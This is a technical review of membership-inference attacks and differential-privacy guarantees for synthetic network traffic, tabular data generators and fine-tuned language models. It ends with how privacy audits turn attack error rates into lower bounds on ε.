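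- NetDiffusion turns each trace into an image with one row per packet and one pixel per header bit, and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on these images.
- NetSSM turns each byte into a token, a numbered symbol, and learns to predict the next one, as a language model does.

Chu and colleagues divided two collections of real traffic into three sub-datasets each. One collection came from macOS, Ubuntu and Windows computers on a test network, and the other from Meet, Teams and Webex calls in 15 households. They cut every trace to ten packets and kept 10,000 traces per sub-dataset. Half of these became 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members of the target model's training set. They drew ten random training sets for shadow models from the other half. They trained 180 shadow models without differential privacy and 720 with it, using four values of ε and a fixed δ of 10⁻⁵.

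The attacker in this experiment could read the model's internal outputs. These were the discriminator's scores in NetShare, the predicted noise in NetDiffusion, and the scores for each possible next token in NetSSM. A classifier learned to separate members from non-members using the shadow models' outputs.

The table gives the lowest and highest advantage across the six sub-datasets, next to the upper limit that (ε, δ) sets for any attack. The published precision and recall for NetShare and NetSSM are consistent with the false positive rates only if both metrics are averaged over members and non-members. In that case, the advantage is 2 × averaged recall − 1.

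| ε | Limit on advantage | NetShare (GAN) | NetDiffusion (diffusion) | NetSSM (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 0.74 to 0.96 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.72 to 0.98 | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.58 to 0.96 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.78 to 0.96 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.80 to 0.98 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

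### The token model

NetSSM is the only one of the three that shows a clear difference between training with and without differential privacy. The attack worked very well without it and not at all with it, even at ε = 4, where a Gaussian trade-off curve would still allow an advantage of about 0.35. The gap between test and training loss also fell, from more than twice the training loss to nearly zero.

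Some of this protection may come from the model learning the traffic poorly. Classifiers trained on NetSSM's synthetic traffic identified the operating system perfectly at every ε, but a couple of header fields are enough for that task. Every packet in the real Mac traffic came from one address, while the synthetic version at ε = 0.1 had 35 source addresses on average. On the video calls, classifiers trained on NetSSM's traffic did little better than guessing, with or without differential privacy. The private model had learned some coarse patterns, but the experiment doesn't show how much a better model at the same ε would leak.

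The guarantee also covers only one trace at a time. In the video data, 15 households produced all the traces, so each household accounts for an average of about 170 of a model's 2,500 training traces. At ε = 0.1 per trace, a household's effective ε is about 17. Chu and colleagues point to separate work on attacks that look for any traffic from a given user, rather than for one particular trace, in the training data.

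### The diffusion model

Chu and colleagues were surprised that their attack on NetDiffusion failed even when the model was trained without differential privacy, since earlier work had found diffusion models more vulnerable than GANs. They suggest that the training images contain too little information to memorise. Most of each image is a single colour that marks unused header bits. The average entropy, a measure of pixel variety, was 0.03 bits, compared with 1.61 for MNIST and 6.96 for CIFAR-10. In their explanation, the model learns the content that all the images share, which does not help an attacker distinguish members from non-members.

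Chu and colleagues found that by the end of non-private training on the video data, NetDiffusion's loss was about 32% higher on held-out images than on training images. They attribute the difference to overfitting to the images' average structure. But held-out images of the same class share that structure, so learning it should lower both losses. Yeom and colleagues' result implies that when the two losses differ, a simple attack using the loss should have at least some advantage.

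The attack more likely failed because of the score it used. Its classifier received the noise that the model predicted, but apparently not the noise that the attacker had added. A good denoiser's prediction looks like the added noise, which is random and unrelated to membership. The evidence of membership is in the small error between the two, which Sebag and colleagues used on MNIST. Chu and colleagues also suggest that NetDiffusion's final step, which corrects malformed packets, might hide membership, but their attack used the predicted noise and did not involve that step.

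The attack also failed against the non-private model, so its failure against the private ones is no evidence of what differential privacy achieved, or that diffusion models are safer for this kind of data.

### The GAN and its guarantee

At ε = 0.1, no attack can have an advantage above 0.05 if the guarantee is valid, but the attack on NetShare reached between 0.80 and 0.98. With 5,000 test traces, the difference is too large to be due to chance. The attack also exceeded the corresponding limits on all six sub-datasets at ε = 0.5, five at ε = 2 and one at ε = 4.

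Misunderstanding the privacy unit would not be enough to explain this either. NetShare trains on a single file, so Chu and colleagues joined all the traces, which makes it unclear what counted as one record. If the unit was a single packet, a ten-packet trace would have an effective ε of about 1, and the limit would rise only to 0.46. Either the stated ε does not apply to the finished models, or the attack detects something other than whether a single trace was in the training data.

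Chu and colleagues took the final checkpoint, or saved set of weights, from training without privacy protection and fine-tuned it with differential privacy for ten passes through the data. If the earlier training used the same traces, they influenced the checkpoint's weights without any clipping or noise. The stated ε would then cover only the fine-tuning, and the whole training run would have no finite ε.

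The paper implies that the traces were the same but does not state it. Chu and colleagues reused each shadow training set for the private versions, and their overfitting plots show the fine-tuning as a continuation of the non-private run. Starting from a checkpoint is legitimate if the checkpoint comes from public data, because its weights then do not depend on whether a given private record is in the training set.

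The attack may also have distinguished whole datasets or models instead of individual records. According to the paper, the discriminator's scores belong to generated samples. Chu and colleagues labelled a score "member" if they had conditioned the model on its training data and "non-member" if they had used held-out data. A classifier could learn any difference between the two procedures, such as how the code prepared each file, and the same difference would appear in the target model. Differential privacy at the level of one trace does not hide which of two sets of 2,500 traces someone fed to the model.

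The results fit this second explanation somewhat better. The attack's average advantage was 0.83 without differential privacy, 0.84 at ε = 4 and 0.85 at ε = 0.1, whereas it should have fallen as noise increased if the attack were detecting what the checkpoint had memorised. On the video data, five passes of private fine-tuning cut the relative difference between test and training loss from about 15% to nearly zero, with no visible effect on the attack. Faulty private training code is a third possibility, since audits have found such errors in other implementations.

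Retraining NetShare privately from random weights would show whether the checkpoint matters. Researchers could test the other explanation by mixing members and non-members in one file and scoring each real trace separately.

### Mode collapse

Chu and colleagues attribute the result to mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of output. Many packet properties have only a few common values, so the generator can score well against the discriminator by repeating them. The median feature variance in NetShare's private synthetic data was 99.46% lower than in the real data. In their explanation, the discriminator overfits to the common values, and the noise added during training can't undo the collapse.

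The measurement supports the claim that NetShare collapsed, but collapse can't raise the limit on the attacker's advantage. The differential privacy guarantee covers every outcome of training, including an overfitted discriminator and a generator that always produces the same packet. If the private training was valid from the start, adding one trace could barely change the probability of any of these outcomes. Values shared by almost all traces also do little to identify one of them. Mode collapse could explain why fine-tuning left the checkpoint's behaviour unchanged, but any leak would then come from the non-private training.

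### Private generators for tables

Tabular data, such as bank or hospital records, allow a wider choice of private generators. *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation* (Zuo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) builds private versions of two neural generators, CTGAN and TVAE. CTGAN is a GAN that can request records with a particular value in one column, such as customers who have defaulted. Like the private GANs for images, DP-CTGAN adds noise only to the discriminator's updates. For each real record in a random batch, it picks a random column and requests a synthetic record with the same value in that column. It then computes and clips one gradient for each pair of records. This gradient covers the discriminator's scores for both records and a penalty that stabilises training.

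Simply switching to noisy gradients would leave several features of the original CTGAN unprotected. CTGAN groups numerical values into bins that it fits to the private data, selects records with rare values more often, and computes the stabilising penalty from a whole batch at once. Zuo and colleagues use evenly spaced bins instead, assuming that each column's minimum and maximum are public. They also sample records at equal rates and compute the penalty separately for each pair.

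Zuo and colleagues treat the generator's update as post-processing, but the generator's loss also measures whether each synthetic record has the requested value. If the requested values come from real records, the generator receives private information without noise. The paper doesn't make clear where these values come from, so this part of the design still needs checking.

TVAE is a variational autoencoder. Its compressing and reconstructing networks both train on real data, so DP-TVAE adds noise to the updates of both.

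Other private generators do not use a neural network. They build tables, called marginals, that count how many records have each combination of values in a few columns. They then add noise to the counts and sample new records from a distribution that fits the noisy tables. A table of age group and diagnosis might count 40 people in their sixties with diabetes, and the generator might work from a noisy count of 42.3. Adding one person changes one cell of each table by 1, so the noise has to hide a change of that size in every table the method uses. PrivBayes, for example, chooses which columns depend on which others, then samples each column from noisy tables for the columns it depends on. *NetDPSyn* (2024) applies the marginal approach to network traffic.

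In *Graphical vs. Deep Generative Models*, Ganev, Xu and De Cristofaro (2024) found that graphical methods, which model how columns depend on each other, spread the privacy budget ε across columns and struggle with wide tables when training time is fixed. Neural generators spread it across training steps, which makes their behaviour less predictable as the data's dimensions change. A comparison at equal ε can therefore favour either type of generator, depending on the shape of the table.

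### The attack on financial data

Zuo and colleagues tested their generators on six datasets, mostly from banking and credit. Their attack tries to determine whether one chosen record, given a false label to make it unusual, was in the training data. They trained ten pairs of shadow models, one model in each pair with that record and one without, and generated many synthetic datasets of 1,000 records from each model. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of dataset by how often each value appeared in each column, and tested it on synthetic datasets from one further pair of models.

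The table shows the share of correct answers, where guessing gives 0.50. Utility is the balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the two classes) of a classifier trained on the synthetic data and tested on real data. Guessing again gives 0.50, and training on real data gives an average of 0.68. The rows with ε = ∞ use the private design without noise.

| Generator | ε | Attack success, lowest to highest | Mean attack success | Mean utility |
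|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-CTGAN | 1 | 0.49 to 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| DP-CTGAN | 5 | 0.49 to 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| DP-CTGAN | 10 | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| DP-CTGAN | ∞ | 0.47 to 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| DP-TVAE | 1 | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| DP-TVAE | 5 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DP-TVAE | 10 | 0.49 to 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| DP-TVAE | ∞ | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

DP-TVAE's low leakage does not count in its favor, because its synthetic data were almost useless. On several datasets it stopped producing the rarer class. On one of them, at ε = 5 and ε = 10, every synthetic record belonged to the same class, so Zuo and colleagues could not train a classifier. DP-TVAE's utility averages at those two ε values cover only the other five datasets.

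On the Adult census data, DP-CTGAN's utility was 0.68 at ε = 1 and 0.73 at ε = 10, compared with 0.82 for the real data. The attack's success was 0.51 at both values of ε, but this is weak evidence of privacy because its success was also around 0.50 against the four generators without differential privacy. Most often, the attack's classifier gave the same answer for every synthetic dataset.

This failure is unsurprising given the set-up. On Adult, each shadow model trained on about 7,800 records, so one extra record changes the share of any value by about 0.0001. When half the records have a value, its share in a sample of 1,000 varies by about 0.016 by chance. An attacker therefore can't detect the unusual record from column frequencies unless the generator greatly over-represents it. A few results were far from 0.50 in either direction, including 0.41 for the original CTGAN on credit card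 data, but with only one pair of test models, random differences between two training runs could produce such results. Zuo and colleagues conclude that low attack success on data like these doesn't show that the records are well protected.

### Attack testbeds and PATE-GAN

Running many attacks reduces the risk that a single weak one makes a generator look safe. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied 13 attacks to nine generators on 48 datasets and reported the best result for each synthetic dataset. The attacks use only synthetic data and, in some cases, a reference sample from the same population. The only differentially private generator tested was PATE-GAN, which trains many "teacher" discriminators on separate parts of the data, so each record can influence only one teacher. A "student" discriminator then learns from noisy combinations of the teachers' outputs.

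At ε = 1, PATE-GAN had the lowest average AUC of the nine generators, 0.536, but the non-private CTGAN was only slightly higher at 0.544. On the ten datasets where the attacks did best, the best attack identified an average of 19% of the members of PATE-GAN's training data at ε = 1, and about 25% at ε = 5 and ε = 10, without flagging any non-members. Ward and colleagues present this as evidence that a private generator can still fail to protect people.

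A true positive rate of 19% at a false positive rate of exactly zero would contradict the guarantee, which limits the true positive rate to δ in that case. To reach 19% at ε = 1, an attack needs an actual false positive rate of at least 7%. But the measured rate can be zero even when the actual rate is higher if the test includes few non-members. This experiment used a tenth of each dataset as non-members, up to 1,000, so a dataset of 1,000 records supplied only 100.

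Selecting the strongest attack and the worst datasets adds to the problem. With 100 non-members and an uninformative score, about 1% of members would on average score above every non-member. For the best of 13 independent attacks, the figure would be about 3%, and choosing the ten worst datasets out of 48 raises it again. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds doesn't remove this effect because all five used the same split between members and non-members. Luck may not account for the whole 19%, and an implementation error could also contribute. Choosing the attack and dataset first, then measuring on fresh records, would help separate these two causes.

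The best-performing method in many of these tests was a local likelihood attack, which Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, describe in detail. The attacker estimates the population's probability density from a reference sample R, then repeats the estimate with the record x added. The score compares the two estimates at the ten synthetic records s closest to x:

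score(x) = Σₛ [log density of s given R and x − log density of s given R].

A generator that has overfitted to x tends to produce records near x that would be unlikely given R alone. Adding x to R makes those records more probable, which raises the score. Ward and colleagues proved, for a simple model of overfitting, that the average difference in score between members and non-members grows in proportion to the extra probability the generator places near its training records.

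In a benchmark of 1,525 synthetic datasets, the attack had its lowest average AUC, about 0.518, against PATE-GAN at ε = 1. That generator also had the worst data quality on all three measures. A classifier trained on its output had an AUC of only about 0.59 on real records, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of privacy from that of poor learning. Even in the 100 runs where the attack did best, which include non-private generators, its average AUC was 0.59. An attacker with only synthetic data seldom learns much from a typical generator, so differential privacy usually has little measurable leakage to remove.

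### Attacks on marginals

The membership game requires only an output that depends on the data, so it can be played against NetDPSyn, which draws synthetic records from noisy counts. Chu and colleagues tested the quality of NetDPSyn's data but did not attack it, reasoning that no one can run a membership attack on a method that doesn't use machine learning. That is true of their own attack, which needs a network's internal scores, but not of membership attacks in general.

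Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, attacked three differentially private generators, MST, PrivBayes and Private-GSD. In their attack, MAMA-MIA, the attacker knows which algorithm produced the synthetic data and can therefore concentrate on the kind of statistics that algorithm preserves. The attack was more accurate than other leading attacks and orders of magnitude faster, and it won a competition for attacks on private synthetic data. An earlier paper, *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes* (2024), presented a separate attack for each of the two generators in its title.

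Ward and colleagues cite the work on MAMA-MIA as a reason to keep the generator's design secret. Secrecy may defeat attacks that depend on the design, but the differential privacy guarantee is meant to hold even when the attacker knows the design. A generator that is safe only while its design is secret has too large an ε or an incorrect implementation.

Dependence between records is another weakness. *TAMIS* (2025), which tests tailored attacks on MST and PrivBayes, suggests that some PrivBayes targets face above-average risk because of correlations the guarantee doesn't account for. For example, if several members of a household have similar records, removing one person's record still leaves the others in the counts.

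### The cluster-overlap attack

In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (December 2025), Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi proposed an attack that needs neither a reference sample nor knowledge of the generator. The attacker draws many synthetic records, clusters similar ones, and takes each cluster's most central record, called its medoid. The idea is that a generator produces dense clusters where its training data were dense, so the medoids should lie close to real people's records.

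Mustaquim and colleagues measured success as the share of medoids within a given distance of a real record. They tested six generators, including the private generators PATE-GAN and PrivBayes, on four datasets. PATE-GAN's medoids were usually farther from real records than those of the non-private generators. According to the text, fewer than 10% of PrivBayes's medoids on the Adult and bank marketing data were within a distance of 0.1 of a real record.

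The paper's table of distances contradicts that last figure. On Adult, 90% of PrivBayes's medoids were within about 0.05 of a real record, and their median distance was smaller than the non-private CTGAN's. On the bank data, at least half of PrivBayes's medoids were within 0.1. The claim that both private generators produced output far from real records therefore holds for PATE-GAN on these datasets, but not for PrivBayes.

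A more basic problem is that every generator trained on the full dataset, so the experiment had no non-members. Mustaquim and colleagues therefore could not compare the medoids' distance to training records with their distance to records of people outside the training data. In a census table, a synthetic married man in his forties who works 40 hours a week will be close to many real people, whether or not any of them was in the training data. Differential privacy allows a generator to learn such common combinations, and useful synthetic data must contain them.

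The attack therefore detects dense parts of the population, not members. To show that it detects membership, the experiment would need to find that the medoids lie closer to the training records than to held-out records from the same source. Even that comparison can be a poor guide. In the *Synth-MIA* experiments by Ward and colleagues, a common measure of whether synthetic records lie closer to training data than to a reference sample had a correlation of only 0.225 with the AUC of the best membership attack.

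## Language models: same budget, different training settings

Comparisons between kinds of generator usually also vary the attack, private training method or data. Hu, Wu and colleagues avoided most of these differences in *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025). They fine-tuned the same language model on the same data many times at the same ε and δ. They changed only the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and adjusted the noise to keep ε and δ fixed. The models differed widely in how much private text they memorised. At ε = 8, some versions of Llama-2-7b revealed more than 80% of the secrets in the test, while others revealed few.

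### The experiment

In the study, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Hu and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, on 33,508 emails from the Enron Corporation. For Llama-2, they used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The values of ε ranged from 1 to 16. Depending on the model and data, they tried 15 to 75 settings, with three or four random seeds each. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement in test loss, so that a model couldn't appear private just because it had learned nothing.

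The Enron secrets were 13 strings, such as email signatures with phone numbers. The TOFU secrets were the genres in which 52 of the authors wrote. Hu and colleagues chose secrets that a model memorised when they fine-tuned it without differential privacy, and measured memorisation in three ways:

- The adversarial compression ratio is the length of a secret divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it. If a 16-token prompt produces a 32-token signature, the ratio is 2.
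- The verbatim memorisation ratio is the share of ten attempts in which the model, given the start of a secret, completes it exactly.
- The attribute inference ratio is the share of authors whose genre appears in at least one of ten answers to a direct question. Llama-2-7b scored 0.135 before fine-tuning and 1 after fine-tuning without differential privacy.

The result of over 80% comes from a version of TOFU that contains three paraphrases of every record alongside the original.

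Training is random, so results would vary somewhat even with identical settings. The table compares the standard deviation of GPT-2's compression ratio due to this randomness with that due to different settings.

| ε | Small model, between settings | Small model, between seeds | Large model, between settings | Large model, between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
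| 4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

Changing the settings had about twice the effect of changing the seed, except for the small model at low ε. The variation between settings grew with ε and model size. It also grew when Hu and colleagues enlarged TOFU with paraphrases. When they instead doubled the dataset by adding new authors, the variation was smaller than on the original TOFU.

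### Learning rate, steps and batch size

To separate the effects of the three settings, Hu and colleagues fitted a linear regression of the memorisation score on the logarithms of those settings. They did this for 92 models based on the small GPT-2 at ε = 4 and 114 based on Llama-2-7b at ε = 16.

| Setting | Coefficient, GPT-2 on Enron (compression ratio) | Coefficient, Llama-2 on TOFU (attribute inference ratio) |
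|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.51 | 0.068 |
| Number of steps | 0.37 | 0.048 |
| Batch size | 0.13 | 0.029 |

Doubling the learning rate therefore adds about 0.35 to GPT-2's compression ratio, while doubling the batch size adds about 0.09. All six coefficients are statistically significant. According to these results, following the usual advice to use large batches, many steps and a high learning rate improves the model at a fixed ε but also increases memorisation.

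Hu and colleagues turned the regression into three rules for predicting which of two models with the same ε memorises less:

1. If one model has a lower value for at least one setting and a higher value for none, it memorises less.
2. If the learning rate and the total computation (batch size times steps) are equal, the model with the larger batch and fewer steps memorises less.
3. If the product of all three settings is equal, the model with the lower learning rate memorises less.

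The rules did better than random guessing in nearly every case, including at values of ε not used in the regression. On TOFU, they became more accurate as ε and the number of paraphrases increased. They failed for the small GPT-2 at ε = 1 when the measure was verbatim memorisation, because almost all the models scored zero and so could not be ranked.

Hu and colleagues also used the rules to choose one model from those that met a minimum quality standard. In almost every case, the chosen model's memorisation was closer to the lowest available than that of the model with the best test loss. But these tests used the same model families and datasets as the regression, and there seems to be no independent replication, so it is unclear how well the rules work elsewhere.

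### Why the settings might matter

One possible cause is that the finished models have different true values of ε. The reported ε is calculated for an attacker who sees the model after every training step, but a user sees only the final version. Noise from later steps can partly hide what the model learned earlier from a record, so the final model's true ε may be lower than the reported one, and the size of the gap depends on the training settings.

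Hu and colleagues tested this on the small GPT-2 with seven training settings. They inserted artificial records, called canaries, and used the model's loss on them to compute an audited ε, a statistical lower bound on the true ε. The audited ε varied between settings, but at ε = 8 its rank correlation with the compression ratio was only −0.13. Its correlation with test loss was −0.71, so models that predicted new emails better tended to show more leakage in the audit. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003, for example, increased memorisation but lowered the audited ε and worsened the test loss from 2.87 to 3.08.

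This test can't rule out the explanation. If each setting counts as one data point, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.79 in absolute value to be statistically significant, and neither figure does. The audit's estimate may also be far below the true ε, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The audit measured the effect of artificial records, while the compression ratio measured secrets that occurred in many emails.

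The reported ε may also be more accurate for some models than for others. Hu and colleagues trained on shuffled batches but calculated ε as if each record had been sampled independently. They consider this irrelevant when comparing models with the same reported ε, but the resulting error could differ between training settings.

They also suggest that the models have different privacy profiles. They calculated the profiles of three runs with the same sampling rate and the same guarantee of ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶, but 150, 500 and 2,000 steps. At larger values of δ, the longer runs had a higher ε, which permits a higher attack advantage. This agrees with the finding that more steps increase memorisation.

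Privacy profiles can't explain the effect of the learning rate, which had the largest coefficient but doesn't enter the privacy accounting. They also fit poorly with the second rule. Guaranteeing ε = 4 on 180,000 records takes a noise multiplier of 0.81 for 1,000 steps with batches of 2,048, and 0.96 for 500 steps with batches of 4,096. Kaissis and colleagues found that runs with more noise were generally riskier at a fixed ε and δ, so the profiles would suggest slightly more leakage from the larger batches. Hu and colleagues instead measured less memorisation with them.

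As ε rose from 1 to 8, the small GPT-2 models' memorisation scores spread out, but their parameters and predictions became slightly more alike, so the wider spread in memorisation was not due to the models being further apart.

### Secrets that occur in several records

The privacy guarantee in these experiments covers one email or one question-and-answer pair, but every secret occurs in more than one. The rarest Enron secret is in 24 emails and the most common is in 925. An author's genre appears in an average of 3.65 TOFU records, or about 15 when each record has three paraphrases.

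In an appendix, Hu and colleagues argue that this matters little for their purpose because they study the variation between models, not whether a given ε protects people well enough. They add that Enron emails are hard to group by user because one email can have several recipients and quote other people's messages. This is a reasonable defence of their main finding, but the experiment remains limited as evidence about the guarantee itself.

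Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, calculated how quickly the guarantee weakens when a secret occurs in k records and δ = 0. They considered any memorisation score between 0 and 1, and asked how much the secret's presence in the data can change the score's expected value. For one record, the answer is the same as the limit on attack advantage. For an even number of records, it is

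1 − e^(−kε/2).

The usual shortcut treats k copies of a record as one record with a budget of kε. At ε = 1 and k = 2, this gives a limit of 0.762, but the exact limit is 0.632.

Suppose a customer's four-digit PIN appears in several emails, and an attacker gets one guess. Without access to the model, the attacker has a 0.01% chance of guessing correctly. Each copy of the PIN can raise the maximum chance from p to the smaller of e^ε·p and 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − p). The table shows these limits for ε = 1 per email.

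| Emails containing the PIN | Greatest change in a 0-to-1 score | Highest chance of extracting the PIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.98 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 91% |

A long random password would stay safe for more copies than a PIN, because the initial chance of guessing it is much lower.

The guarantee rules out almost no leakage of the Enron secrets, even with the tighter limit that a Gaussian trade-off curve would give. Under that curve, μ grows in proportion to the number of copies of a secret. At the smallest ε in the study (ε = 1, with δ = 10⁻⁵), μ is about 0.27 for one email and 6.5 for the 24 emails that contain the rarest secret. An attacker's advantage for that secret could still be as high as about 0.999.

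### Whether ε can certify a model

Hu and colleagues conclude from their results that ε can't be used for certification. Suppose a regulator tests a model with ε = 8, finds an acceptable level of memorisation, and approves every model with an ε of 8 or less. Another developer could train with a higher learning rate, still meet this standard, and produce a model that memorises far more.

The conclusion is sound for a standard based on test results, because a score measured on one model is not an upper limit for others. It doesn't apply to limits proved from ε. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a membership attack's advantage can't exceed 0.46, whatever the learning rate, batch size or number of steps. Hu and colleagues say that proved limits generally don't exist for measures such as the compression ratio. But Che and colleagues' result covers the other two measures, which lie between 0 and 1,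 if the secret occurs in only one record.

A regulator could certify a model using ε if ε is small and the privacy unit includes every copy of the information to be protected. At ε = 8, the limit on a membership attack's advantage is 0.9993 even for a single record, so a certificate would guarantee very little privacy. If the privacy unit is all of one user's emails, the guarantee would cover a secret that the user repeats, but not copies that other people quote in their own emails.

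*The Secret Sharer* (2018) reports an early experiment with a secret that occurred only once. Researchers added one invented sequence to a standard collection of English text and trained seven language models on that text with DP-SGD, at various values of ε. Differential privacy completely removed the memorisation they had found in models trained without it.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, in September 2025. Its developers used differential privacy throughout its initial training on web pages, code and scientific articles. By contrast, using it only for fine-tuning, as in the Enron experiment, doesn't protect anything a model learned earlier. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

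The memorisation test used about a million samples from the training data. The model was given 50 tokens from each sample, and the test checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. The test detected no memorisation, although every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some. With no successes in a million attempts, the true rate for samples chosen this way is probably below about three in a million.

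The guarantee has the same limitation as the one for Enron emails. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. If each copy fits in one sequence, the standard conversion for seven copies gives ε = 14 at δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the whole document. The same text may also appear in different documents.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe this limitation in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*. If a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but it can generally supply information that occurs in many sequences. They recommend using each user's data as the privacy unit when developers can tell which data belong to which user.

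In a 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested language models on about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, the figures were 9.8% and 13.6%.

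This doesn't contradict the developers' result, because random samples from the training data contain fewer frequently repeated passages. However, it's uncertain how much VaultGemma memorised, because Diwan and colleagues couldn't confirm that the passages were in its training data, and language models can sometimes complete text they haven't seen. The researchers also prompted the model 200 times for contact details and twice obtained information that matched a real person, but they don't present this as evidence of memorisation.

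The comparison with Gemma 2 2B doesn't isolate the effect of differential privacy because, as *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) points out, VaultGemma has no exact non-private counterpart. Gemma 2 2B used the same mix of data but is about twice as large, and Gemma 3 1B is the same size but used a different mix. VaultGemma also performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier, so some of the difference may arise because it is worse at predicting text in general.

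Protection can also vary with the kind of text. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on code with and without differential privacy. Private training reduced memorisation for every type of code tested, with the largest reductions in the types that models memorised most easily. For control-flow statements, such as loops and conditions, the reduction was only about 20%. Many programs share similar control flow, so some of the remaining memorisation may be of common patterns, which differential privacy allows a model to learn.

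### Synthetic text

Developers can withhold a language model and release only text it generates. That text has the same guarantee and privacy unit as the model, so a signature that occurs in hundreds of training emails could reappear in synthetic emails without violating the guarantee.

An attacker who has only the synthetic text can't measure the model's loss on a suspected training record. Ponomareva and colleagues describe an attack by Meeus and colleagues that uses the frequencies of short word sequences in the text. A memorised record can slightly change these frequencies even if the model never reproduces it. Records unlike the rest of the training data are usually the easiest to detect in a model, but they can be harder to detect in its output because the model rarely generates anything like them. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for private text generation, uses a similar attack on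 unusual records and compares its success with the theoretical limit at each ε.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, developed a stronger attack. They added 3,000 canaries to the Enron emails, usually ten times each, and held out another 3,000. They then fine-tuned a model on this data without differential privacy, used it to generate 100,000 synthetic emails, and trained a second model on them. If the second model assigned a canary a much higher probability than the original pretrained model did, the canary had probably been in the first model's training data.

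The attack detected more canaries than one based on pairs of adjacent tokens, and it could also reconstruct the endings of some. But it was much less successful than an attack on the fine-tuned model itself, so withholding the model gave considerable protection. These results apply to repeated canaries in a model without a privacy guarantee, so they do not show how much differentially private synthetic text leaks.

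Mitchell and colleagues also audited smaller models that they had fine-tuned with differential privacy. The results depended heavily on the type of canary. Canaries they generated with a language model, using settings that produce unusual but readable text, revealed leakage where every other type gave an estimated μ below 1.35. Mitchell and colleagues call such estimates insignificant, although a μ of 1.35 corresponds to an attack advantage of 0.5.

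## Auditing: why measured leakage differs from the guarantee

A privacy proof puts an upper limit on ε. An audit uses an attack to put a lower limit on it, called the audited ε, so the true value should lie between the two. For most trained models the limits are far apart, and the gap can have several causes unrelated to how private the model is.

### From error counts to a lower limit

The auditor chooses a dataset and one extra record, the canary, and then works in four steps:

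1. Train the model many times with the canary and many times without it, with fresh randomness each time.
2. Run the attack on every model and count its false positives and false negatives.
3. Replace each observed error rate with an upper confidence limit, to allow for luck. Most auditors use the Clopper–Pearson limit, which comes directly from the binomial distribution.
4. Find the smallest ε that would allow error rates this low.

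The last step rearranges the inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. If FPR⁺ and FNR⁺ are the upper limits on the false positive and false negative rates, then

audited ε = ln[(1 − FNR⁺ − δ) / FPR⁺].

The formula also holds with the two error rates exchanged, and the auditor reports the larger result, or zero if both are negative.

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models, half of them with the canary. The attack flags 300 of the 500 models that had it and 50 of the 500 that didn't. The observed false negative rate is 40% and the false positive rate is 10%, which would give an ε of ln(0.60/0.10), or about 1.79. For 95% confidence overall, the auditor uses a 97.5% upper confidence limit for each rate, about 44.5% and 13.0%. The audited ε is then ln(0.555/0.130), or about 1.45. This result would refute a claim of ε = 1 but be consistent with a claim of ε = 8.

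The number of runs limits how large the audited ε can be. Even if the attack made no errors in 1,000 runs, the upper limit on each error rate would be 0.74%, so the audited ε could not exceed 4.9. Reaching ε = 10 would take about 81,000 runs of each kind without an error.

Auditors can get much further with fewer runs by assuming that the algorithm's trade-off curve is Gaussian. They first compute a lower limit on μ,

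audited μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR⁺) − Φ⁻¹(FNR⁺),

and then convert it to ε. The same 1,000 runs give μ ≈ 1.27, which corresponds to ε ≈ 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The increase from 1.45 comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, which fills in rare outcomes that the auditor never observed. An algorithm with ε = 1.8 and δ = 0 could produce the same error counts, and for that algorithm 5.8 would be wrong.

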